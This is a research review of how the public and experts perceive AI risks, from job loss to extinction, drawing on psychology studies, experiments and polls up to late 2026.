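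That difference is larger than it looks, because nearly all of Elsey and Moss's participants gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two. Every cause should therefore have scored higher in the open question, as climate change did (58% against 38%). Many people apparently find extinction from AI plausible when someone mentions it but don't think of it unprompted. Elsey and Moss also suggest that some people did think of it but left it out because it might look silly.

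The probabilities people give seem to depend on what the question brings to mind. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. In a separate experiment, their question mentioned nuclear war, asteroids, AI and engineered pandemics as examples, and the median in the untrained control group was 12%. Different people answered, so the examples may not fully explain the higher figure. An earlier American survey, which Elsey and Moss describe, had a median of about 15% for extinction from AI alone. Extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from all causes combined, so it would be unwise to treat any of these figures as a settled belief.

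Ease of recall explains mistakes about particular dangers well, but it accounts for only a small part of how people rate risks overall. Researchers have not clearly shown that news coverage causes those ratings. People who already worry about AI may also read more about it and remember more of what they read.

### Judging by feeling

People also judge how dangerous a thing is partly by how much they like it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a common pattern in which people who see a technology as riskier also see it as less useful, and vice versa, even though powerful things are often both useful and dangerous. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues tested an explanation in 2000. People who were told that nuclear power had large benefits tended to rate its risks lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. The link between low risk and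 high benefit also became stronger when people had to answer quickly. Finucane and her colleagues concluded that people base both judgements on a general good or bad feeling, and called this the affect heuristic.

On this account, someone who enjoys using a chatbot would judge AI safer in every respect, including those their experience gives no evidence about, such as whether a future model could help a terrorist make a pathogen. Someone who resents AI-generated pictures might find human extinction from AI more believable, though their resentment isn't evidence for it either.

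But the same pattern can come from sensible reasoning. A person who thinks chatbots are usually wrong has grounds for calling them both useless and unsafe. The pattern also isn't universal. Fischhoff and colleagues found little systematic relationship between the perceived risks and benefits of their 30 items, and most investors in Just Capital's survey expected AI to raise unemployment but still benefit society. Many people who run AI companies describe their products as both enormously valuable and possibly catastrophic, which is hard to explain by a single good or bad feeling.

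### Why job loss and extinction feel different

Losing a job to AI and dying in an AI catastrophe are far apart on the psychometric scales.

| | Losing a job to AI | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control over one's own risk | Some, by retraining or saving | Almost none |
| How many people it hits at once | One person, one firm or one occupation | Everyone |
| Is it fatal? | Rarely | Always |
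| Do the people exposed understand it? | Most know what unemployment is like | Nobody has experienced it |
| Do scientists understand it? | Decades of data on layoffs, little on AI | No past cases, and experts disagree |
| Is it new? | A new cause of an old misfortune | Yes |

Job displacement is moderately dreadful and fairly familiar. Extinction is at the far end of both scales, more dreadful and less familiar than nuclear power, so it should frighten people much more than job displacement does. These placements are based on what the scales mean, not on survey ratings.

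People often give extinction less priority than smaller dangers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to get them involved, while those about extinction did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want the public to demand regulation, and a message can fail to motivate people who still believe it. But Coleman and colleagues, who weren't trying to persuade anyone to campaign, found something similar when they had Americans rank eight issues by importance. Preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another of their surveys, the median participant said extinction would have to be 30% likely to become society's top priority.

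People's priorities don't seem to come from judging that a 5% chance is too low to matter. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants about a threat to a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability at which extinction would become the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. Yet when the same participants divided limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare, they gave no more to preventing extinction than the control group did.

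Ease of recall explains part of this. Many people have been in a meeting with HR, and anyone can imagine one. Coleman and colleagues call extinction unprecedented and abstract, and its size may add less to people's concern than the number of lives lost would suggest. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that people want to prevent extinction but don't see it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone but from which humanity recovers.

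Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people push away reminders of death. This theory deserves less weight than the others because a large replication project, Many Labs 4, failed to reproduce one of its classic effects. A simpler explanation may be that people worry most about what they can do something about. On a scale from 1 to 7, Coleman and colleagues' participants rated governments' ability to reduce the risk of extinction at 5.8 and a typical citizen's at 3.0.

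A paralegal's firm buys software that drafts contracts, then lets one of her colleagues go. A month later, she might put her chance of losing her job this year at 3% and the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, yet lie awake only over the job. The job loss would come sooner, she can picture it, and she could prepare for it by looking at training courses. Her brother, who has spent years reading detailed scenarios of AI takeover, may picture extinction as easily as she pictures losing her job, and sleep worse than she does. The scenarios may be right, but his finding them easy to imagine isn't evidence that they are.

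Experiments at the University of Zurich suggest that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remain alert to its present harms.

### How a warning grows or fades

Most people learn about AI's dangers from others. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why risks that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern and heavy costs. In their account, news of a hazard passes through journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, each of whom can make the hazard seem larger or smaller. The public response then leads to effects such as lost sales, lawsuits or new laws, which generate more news. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, killed nobody directly but did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry.

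For AI, this suggests that one vivid case could matter more than many expert statements. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even though a 2023 statement on extinction risk by prominent researchers and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development got worldwide coverage. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on young people, including a teenager named Adam Raine, who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The timing fits the theory well, although searches measure curiosity, and someone who looks up regulation may be for or against it.

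Kasperson and colleagues proposed a framework rather than running an experiment, and the framework is hard to prove wrong because researchers can attribute a strong public reaction to amplification of the signal and a weak one to its fading. To tell which has happened, they need to know how large the danger is. Engineers could estimate the radiation released at Three Mile Island, but nobody has a comparable measurement for an AI takeover. Anyone who says the media have amplified this risk has therefore already assumed it is small.

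### Worldview and the white male effect

In 1994 James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported a survey in which about 1,500 Americans rated 25 hazards. White men gave every hazard a lower average rating than white women, non-white men or non-white women did. Most white men's ratings were similar to the other groups', but about 30% of white men rated the risks extremely low and pulled down the group's average. This 30% tended to be better educated, richer and more conservative, and to trust institutions more.

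In a 2007 study of about 1,800 Americans, Dan Kahan, Slovic and colleagues classified people by whether they favoured hierarchy or equality, and whether they put the individual or the community first. Low concern about environmental dangers was concentrated among white men with hierarchical and individualist views. To explain this, Kahan and colleagues argued that people resist evidence of a danger when accepting it would threaten something that gives their group its standing. For example, a man who has built his career in heavy industry, as his friends have, has more to lose by agreeing that industry poisons rivers. Kahan calls the wider theory cultural cognition.

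Politics hasn't divided people on AI in the way the theory's usual pattern for industrial risks would suggest, with people who admire business and dislike regulation being calmer. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Castelo and Ward link conservatism to more aversion to AI that makes important decisions, not less. If those values do explain the white male effect, it might have little to do with financial security, even though the calmest men tend to have more money.

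Critics have also questioned how much worldviews explain. Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, challenged the older Cultural Theory from which Kahan's work descends, and estimated that it explained about 5% of the variation in perceived risk in other work. Kahan and colleagues used different questions, so that figure doesn't apply directly to their work. But their questions have another weakness. Some ask whether government interferes too much, and people who say yes are, unsurprisingly, also sceptical of dangers that governments would have to regulate.

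### Four profiles of concern

Some researchers group people by their whole set of answers about AI instead of explaining one fear at a time. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) used an August 2024 Pew survey in which 5,255 US adults answered nine questions about AI. Six measured concern about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, false information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs. The other three covered excitement, trust and regulation. The study used latent class analysis, which assumes that the population is a mixture of a few hidden groups and finds the groups whose typical answers best reproduce the data.

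The survey sorted adults into four groups. The largest, with 43% of adults, was mostly "very concerned" about every harm. Another 29%, a group the researchers labelled "Extreme Alarm", was mostly "extremely concerned". A further 17.5% were mostly "somewhat concerned", and the remaining 10.6% were the least worried and the most likely to be excited. Even in the most alarmed group, job loss caused less extreme concern than impersonation or misuse of personal data. None of the nine questions mentioned extinction, so a person could be in "Extreme Alarm" without having thought about the possibility.

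Three of the groups differ mainly in whether people chose "somewhat", "very" or "extremely", so the groups look more like levels on a single scale than different kinds of people, as Rafe and colleagues regard them. The most alarmed group also rated dangerous driving as a more serious local problem than the least worried group did. That may mean that some people worry more about everything, or only that some people choose the strongest answer to any question.

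Age, sex, race, income and politics together helped very little in predicting a person's group, scoring 0.025 on a measure of fit where 0 means no help at all. Men had about twice women's odds of being in the least worried group rather than the largest one. Black respondents had 40% higher odds than white respondents of being in the most alarmed group, which fits the white male effect. Contrary to that effect, Hispanic respondents had 64% higher odds than white respondents of being in the least worried group.

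Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 and found much the same. They asked about eight possible developments, including faked election videos, robot carers and the loss of a satisfying job, and combined the answers into a concern score from 1 to 7. Women scored 0.27 points higher than men, other things being equal. Neither being white nor supporting either main party made a detectable difference. Education didn't predict concern, although more educated people were more likely to support developing AI. People may therefore agree about the dangers but disagree about whether to develop AI.

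Attitudes predicted larger differences in concern. Concern rose by 0.22 points for each additional point of agreement, on a seven-point scale, that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI applications. People who agreed most strongly were thus about 1.3 points more concerned than those who disagreed most strongly, a gap nearly five times the one between women and men. But wanting scientists to be careful with AI is close to being concerned about it, so this explains less than it seems to.

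People with higher incomes were more concerned in Palm and colleagues' survey, and less likely to be in Rafe and colleagues' least worried group. Both effects were small, but they count against the idea that money makes people calm about AI in general. Wealth doesn't protect people from faked videos, and it may attract scammers.

### Danger to others and danger to oneself

People who see AI as a threat to jobs may expect the losses to fall on others. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, surveyed over 1,500 workers. Its report, *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, states that 42% saw AI as a threat to the availability or quality of jobs, while 28% saw it as an opportunity. When it came to their own careers, only 24% saw a threat and 31% saw an opportunity.

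The wording may even have narrowed the gap, because it takes less pessimism to agree with the statement about careers. That statement was only that AI "could harm" the worker's opportunities or job satisfaction, while the one about jobs in general was that AI threatened to "significantly reduce" them.

Workers who think they face less risk than others may be fooling themselves. Psychologists have known about this kind of optimism since at least 1980, when Neil Weinstein reported that students at an American college thought themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer a range of misfortunes. Most of them can't have been right, because the average student faces the average risk.

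A gap like EIG's can appear even when nobody is mistaken, though. Suppose 100 workers know that AI will eliminate 20 of their jobs, and know which ones. All 100 could reasonably call AI a threat to jobs, but only 20 would call it a threat to their own, a gap of 80 points. To find a bias, a pollster would have to ask for probabilities. If the 100 workers expected 20 jobs to go but on average put their own chance of losing one at 10%, their answers would be inconsistent, because those chances add up to only 10 jobs. They would be either too hopeful about themselves or too gloomy about everyone else.

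The second mistake, overestimating the danger to other people, is easy to make with AI. A nurse knows how much of her day she spends calming relatives and finding missing equipment, which no chatbot does for her, but she knows an accountant's job mainly from headlines about accounting software. An accountant who spends half the week persuading clients to hand over their receipts may make the same mistake about nurses. Because people know their own jobs better, their optimism about those jobs could be more accurate than their pessimism about everyone else's.

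People have little room to believe that extinction would harm others but spare them, because it would kill everyone. Someone who expects to die of old age first may still feel exempt. But people who are calm about extinction usually have to think it unlikely or far off, or avoid thinking about it, whereas those who are calm about job losses may just expect them to happen to somebody else.

### Beliefs, AI use and income

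EIG also found that workers who didn't use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to call it a threat to jobs, and 18 points more likely to call it a threat to their own career. No other difference it found was as large. EIG suggests that using AI may show people its limits, or how it can help them. People who enjoy a tool may also come to think it harmless. It's also possible that people who already feared or disliked AI chose not to use it.

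Gloomy beliefs about the economy came next. Workers who thought that good jobs were hard to find, that America no longer valued hard work, or that their own careers were unsatisfying were 18 to 26 percentage points more likely to see a threat to jobs, and 9 to 15 points more likely to see one to their own career. EIG then compared how much workers' beliefs, AI use and characteristics such as income, occupation, age and sex helped explain their worry. Of what the three explained together, beliefs accounted for about 47% for worry about jobs in general and 45% for worry about one's own career. AI use accounted for 37% to 38%, and the other characteristics for 16% to 17%.

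Those figures add up to 100% because they are shares of the differences in worry that EIG's model could explain, which may be a small part of the total. The method adds the sets to the model in every possible order and averages how much each one contributes. For example, suppose beliefs alone explain 8% of all the differences in worry, AI use alone explains 6%, and both together explain 10%, because they overlap. Beliefs add 8 points if they go in first and 4 if they go in second, for an average of 6. AI use adds 6 points or 2, for an average of 4. Beliefs therefore account for 60% of what the model explains, although 90% of the differences remain unexplained.

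In EIG's results, beliefs predict worry better than income or occupation does, though they may not predict it well. Income still matters for worry about jobs. Workers earning less than $50,000 were more likely than others to see a threat to jobs in general, and 8 to 9 percentage points more likely to see one to their own career. Service workers were more worried about jobs in general, but workers' worry about their own careers did not clearly differ by occupation.

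Income may also affect fear of AI indirectly, by shaping people's beliefs about the job market. A worker who has spent two years failing to find a decent job is likely to be badly paid and has good reason to say that decent jobs are hard to find. EIG's method would attribute part of that worker's fear of AI to pessimism, even if low pay caused the pessimism.

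## What changes people's minds about AI risk

If beliefs about AI and the economy predict worry better than income does, the next question is what changes those beliefs. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans expected AI to mean fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024, with the largest change among young adults.

| Expect AI to mean fewer US jobs | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
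| Ages 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| Ages 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| Ages 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

The share expecting more jobs was only 5% both times. The share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10%, and the share who weren't sure fell from 16% to 14%.

The share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT spread, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. So overall concern did not rise in the two years when many more people came to expect job losses. Adults under 30 were the exception, with their concern rising from 39% to 55% over the same two years.

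Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, found a faster change. In April 2025, 56% thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, and eleven months later 70% did. Most people with jobs were still not concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, but the share who were rose from 21% to 30%.

Fears about jobs and extinction don't always rise and fall together. YouGov (2025) reported that since March 2025 more Americans had become concerned about AI ending the human race, while fewer expected it to cut jobs in their own industry. YouGov (2026) found in the spring that 64% expected fewer jobs in the country and 41% of employed people expected fewer in their own industry.

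### Opinion after September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later a senior safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes how both statements spread around the world.

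Polls from 2026 seem to show a large change. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in late May and early June thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that 63% feared that outcome. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has the same title as its March poll, found 73% concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival.

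Most of that climb may come from the wording, as with the polls of low-paid workers, since it is much easier to agree that something "could potentially" happen than that it is "likely". An older poll shows how misleading the sequence is. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% chose "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles. Adding that figure to the sequence before Jain's would imply that the fear of extinction had halved by the following June, which is implausible.

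Questions that a pollster repeats word for word are better evidence, but their results are mixed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September. But when Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, 55% expected more harm in March and 53% did at the end of September. The most likely explanation is that the news made people more afraid of a future catastrophe without changing their view of everyday AI, though the size of the September effect is still unknown. Coxon also can't be responsible for all of that effect, because the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in the same month.

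Fear that AI will cause human extinction has also become more politically divided. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 with recent ones. Worry rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The usual political split over industrial dangers, which was missing from earlier research on AI, may now be forming. Worry about job loss doesn't show the same split. In a large survey from late 2025, 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans were worried about AI's effect on jobs.

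### Using AI

For that survey, published by Anthropic (2026), YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Of those who used AI every day at work, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Both percentages include everyone who chose anything above the lowest point on a five-point scale, so even slight worry counts.

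As an AI company, Anthropic has an interest in the idea that using its product makes people less worried, but it is fairly careful about the cause. It offers much the same explanations as EIG did for a similar gap. It also found that the 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the public about every harm on its list, and it attributed this mainly to the outlook of early adopters. Nearly two thirds of these heavy users described themselves as quick to try new technology, compared with 30% of the public.

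The whole 16-point gap could arise because people who aren't worried about job loss are more likely to choose to use AI. Suppose 640 of 1,000 people are worried, and using AI changes nobody's mind. If 10% of the worried people and 15% of the others use it daily at work, there will be 64 worried users and 54 who aren't worried. Then 54% of users would be worried, the same share as in Anthropic's survey.

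People who use AI daily at work were also less likely than non-users to worry about becoming mentally dependent on it (46% against 62%). This is another hint that general outlook explains much of the difference between the two groups. Using a chatbot might well teach someone that it can't do their job, but it is harder to see why daily use would be equally good evidence against the danger of relying on it too much.

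For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. They encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three office tasks and told the other 537 not to use it. The tasks were improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers then asked both groups about their jobs, AI and politics.

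Using ChatGPT made people 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think that AI was beneficial, both for people like them and in general. It also made them 7 to 10 points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. It made no detectable difference to whether they expected to lose their job to technology in the next five years.

The effect on the perceived threat to humanity is odd, because polishing an email gives people no information about whether a future system could escape human control. They seem to be judging the danger by how much they like the technology. The lack of an effect on job fears is less surprising than it seems, since only about one in ten people in the comparison group thought job loss likely, so there was little fear to reduce.

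The average also combines opposite results for people with and without a degree. Among those without one, 6% of people who worked unaided expected to lose their job to somebody better with technology, compared with 14% of those who used ChatGPT. Among graduates, the figures were 11% and 8%, a difference that could be chance. The groups were small and the researchers made many such comparisons, so the result needs replicating. It is plausible, though, because a person who finds the tool awkward may learn from half an hour with it that other people will do better.

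It is doubtful how far this applies to 2026, because the participants used a chatbot that could help with an email, whereas a programmer today may watch an agent finish a day's work. Nationally, wider use of AI hasn't come with less worry. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans using AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% in the same eleven months in which pessimism about jobs rose by 14 points. People who felt they knew a great deal about AI were also more likely to be very concerned about it (50%) than people who felt they knew hardly anything (31%). Personal experience may reduce worry slightly while the other things people hear about AI increase it.

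### Being told that jobs are at risk

Workers' estimates of the risk to their own jobs are easy to influence, at least during a survey. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Half of the workers then saw a figure for the risk in their own occupation, and the other half saw nothing.

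Golin and Rauh told some of the people who saw a risk estimate that it came from expert economists at Oxford, and told others that the same estimate was the opinion of people in similar jobs. They took it from Oxford economists' analysis of a 2020 survey in which workers guessed their own risk. They only needed a number that would surprise people and don't claim it was accurate, so the experiment shows how workers react to a risk estimate, whether or not it is a good one. The two descriptions had broadly similar effects, though attributing the estimate to fellow workers moved views on redistribution slightly more than attributing it to experts.

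Workers who saw a figure 50 to 100 points above their own guess wanted the average income tax rate to be 4 percentage points higher, and the basic income they favoured more than doubled. Surprises that large were probably uncommon, since even in the most worried broad occupations the average guess was only about 50%. Bad news also made people say they were more likely to join a union, and it raised support for government retraining schemes. Good news had much weaker effects overall.

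These effects are smaller than a simple comparison of frightened and unfrightened workers would suggest. Among workers who saw no figure, those who felt entirely safe wanted an average tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing their job wanted a rate of about a third. That gap is more than 18 points, whereas a very large piece of bad news changed the preferred rate by 4 points. This is partly because seeing one number doesn't fully replace what a person believed before. It is probably also because people who already favour high taxes, or who have had a hard time at work, are more afraid of automation.

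*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found that political speeches also influence opinion. The study was conducted in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, who read either an invented politician's statement about automation and AI or no statement. One version promised new jobs and higher productivity, one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and one said the future was uncertain and could bring both.

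Among people shown no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer. People who had been hopeful about the technology reacted more to the pessimistic statement, and gloomy people reacted more to the optimistic one, so the statements brought opinions closer together. Some of this convergence is unavoidable, because a person who already expects disaster can't become much more pessimistic.

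Most participants knew little about AI, so they had little basis for judging a politician's claims. Only 24% correctly answered that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, below the 33% expected from random guessing among the three options.

### An evening of argument about extinction

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, and afterwards the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers that 89 of them gave just before and just after the event.

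The audience was already alarmed before Soares spoke. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, was between 40% and 60%. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' survey put the chance of extinction from *any* cause this century at 5%. The questions differ, and Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, but the main reason for the gap must be that people who go to a talk on why AI will kill everyone are unusual.

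The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median answer afterwards was 60% to 80%, which makes the shift look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven wide ranges and the middle person only had to move up one.

Newcomers raised their estimates of the risk the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Their average rise was 12 points, compared with 3 points for people who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The groups had started from similar estimates, so higher starting estimates don't explain why no expert went up.

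One reason could be that people who have known an argument for years have already taken it into account, so hearing it again gives them no new reason to worry. Or the experts may have known the best replies, which an hour on stage couldn't cover. Either way, the newcomers' 12-point shift measures how persuasive the argument sounds at first hearing, not how strong it is. An equally persuasive event with a sceptic might have moved the same 15 people 12 points the other way.

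The study had no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring. People may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, although the poll was anonymous. Anyone who left unimpressed before the end would be missing from the 89.

### Whether one fear crowds out another

Some critics think warnings of extinction do harm even when they persuade people, because the public has limited attention and will give less of it to biased algorithms, fraud and lost jobs. A related charge is that these warnings serve the people who make them, since an AI company might rather discuss a hypothetical catastrophe than the damage its products do now.

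In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In three online studies, about 10,800 people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more.

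The September 2026 polls fit this well. After weeks of news about extinction, Quinnipiac's respondents were as likely to expect everyday harm from AI as they had been in March. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

So people seem able to worry more about one AI risk without worrying less about others. Legislative time and front-page space are closer to fixed, however. A parliament that spends its one AI bill of the year on extinction may never address fraud, even if every voter is worried about both. Experiments on individuals' feelings can't rule that out.

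### From worry to action

Haslberger, Battiston and Kestin and their colleagues all took their measurements in the same sitting as whatever they were testing, at most about an hour later. Golin and Rauh's main effects likewise come from the same survey that showed workers the figure. A shift of a few points on the day may be gone a month later, when people have forgotten the talk or the number and other news has taken its place. The national trends have lasted longer, but their cause is uncertain because they don't come from randomized experiments.

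Policy views changed in most of the experiments, though not always because people had become more afraid. Workers in Golin and Rauh's study became more supportive of government retraining after bad news about their own jobs. So did participants in Haslberger and colleagues' study, after an experience that left them more positive about AI and no more worried for themselves. They also placed themselves further to the left politically. The researchers' explanation is that people who found ChatGPT useful felt safe but expected others to lose out, and wanted the government to help those people.

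Behaviour has changed much less. Golin and Rauh found no significant effect on workers' plans to retrain or change occupation, which are the precautions most within a worker's control. The union result is also only an intention, and Battiston and colleagues found a large gap between intention and action. When they offered participants three real petitions on Change.org, almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. The balanced and optimistic statements also reduced willingness to sign by around 3 percentage points, even though the balanced one had made people more likely to want politicians to act.

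Even voters who think AI is likely to cause extinction rarely name it as a top issue. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or 25% of all voters, left AI off their list. Voters could choose only two issues, and some may have put more immediate concerns first, such as rent or medical bills. Still, if they believed in extinction the way they believe in a likely rent increase, they would presumably rank AI higher.

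Worry about AI also doesn't stop people from using it. In the Yahoo News survey where 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. It is consistent to worry about AI and still use it, because one person's decision not to use it won't prevent a catastrophe.

People's worry about AI is clear when it is easy to express and the government would be the one to act. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, 47% thought companies should slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it, and in October Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is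 developing too fast* (2026) put that majority at 64%. But the public had wanted more regulation well before Coxon resigned. In the spring, 75% of YouGov's respondents said AI should be more regulated, and 74% of Quinnipiac's said the government wasn't doing enough, up from 69% a year earlier. Even Anthropic's heaviest users, who worried less than the public about every harm listed, were slightly more likely than other Americans to want the government involved.

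## Where AI experts and the public disagree

AI experts and the public largely agree on regulation. In 2024, both were more likely to worry that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. They were also about equally worried about false information, but their levels of worry about jobs differed widely. When forecasters estimated the probability of a deadly or very costly AI accident or attack, the experts' estimate was nearly twice the public's.

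The results on regulation, false information and jobs come from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts in the summer and autumn of 2024. The experts were US residents who had published work on AI, so they may know a great deal about training models but no more than anyone else about labour markets.

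### Jobs, personal harm and false information

Pew found that 51% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of experts. The gap was wider when Pew asked whether AI was more likely to benefit or harm them personally. Among experts, 76% expected to benefit and 15% expected harm. Among the public, 24% expected to benefit, 43% expected harm and the rest weren't sure.

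On job loss, 56% of the public and 25% of experts were extremely or very concerned. Part of that gap reflects different forecasts, with 64% of the public and 39% of experts expecting AI to mean fewer jobs over the coming decades, while 14% of the public and 33% of experts expected little difference. *A 50-Point Gap*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes these forecasts from Stanford University's annual AI report, and they apparently come from the same Pew survey.

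Forecasts don't seem to fully explain the disagreement, though. For every 100 members of the public who expected fewer jobs, about 88 were highly concerned about job loss, compared with about 64 for every 100 experts who expected fewer jobs. The people who were concerned weren't necessarily those who expected fewer jobs, but the figures suggest that experts who expect job losses are less troubled by them, perhaps because most expect to benefit from AI themselves. The public's forecast has become gloomier since then, and the experts' may have too.

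Experts weren't calmer about every occupation. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 62% of them thought truck drivers were at risk, while a third of adults thought AI wouldn't affect that job. This fits another Pew finding, that 51% of experts but only 19% of the public thought AI would be better than people at driving passengers. Confidence in the technology can make people more pessimistic about workers whose jobs it could do.

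Similar shares of experts (70%) and the public (66%) were highly concerned about people getting false information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about bias. The public was more worried than the experts about impersonation and the misuse of personal data, but at least six in ten experts were highly concerned about each. Experts were nearly three times as likely to be highly concerned about false information as about job loss, while the public's concern about the two was similar.

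Most of the public (62%) and most experts (53%) had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Most also had little or no confidence in companies' ability to develop and use AI responsibly (59% of the public and 55% of experts).

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found another large gap in a mostly European sample. The survey, conducted in 2025 and published in November 2026, covered 76 practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public. Practitioners had to work in AI and rate their own general and technical knowledge of it at 3 or more out of 5. Of the public, 83% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 46% of practitioners. Asked about the future, 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners expected a negative effect.

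The 83% is a poor guide to public opinion. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people fill in each other's surveys, and 30% of their public sample worked in technology outside AI. Just Capital's public sample was far more hopeful, with 70% expecting AI to be good for society. Still, the 37-point gap is far too large to be chance, even with only 76 practitioners.

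Perhaps more surprisingly, nearly half of the practitioners, who develop or research AI, thought it was doing society more harm than good. Loakman and Lin suggest that some may stay in the field to steer it in a better direction. The practitioners also had much the same list of worries as the public, with the reliability of information at the top.

One of the sharper disagreements was over whether companies should be free to train models on copyrighted work without consent. Only 4% of the public thought they should, compared with 31% of practitioners. Practitioners stand to benefit, since asking permission is slow and expensive, but 64% of them still opposed the practice.

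### How heavily risk counts against benefit

People can agree on how risky and how useful something is and still disagree about whether it is good or bad, because they weigh risk and usefulness differently. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) measured how much each factor influenced people's overall view of AI. They surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. Each person saw 15 scenarios chosen at random. They used six-point scales to rate how likely each one was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall.

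The journal *AI & Society* has since published the study. Petrova (2026) explains in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the answers date from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. The public sample was German, and most of the experts were researchers in Germany and the Netherlands.

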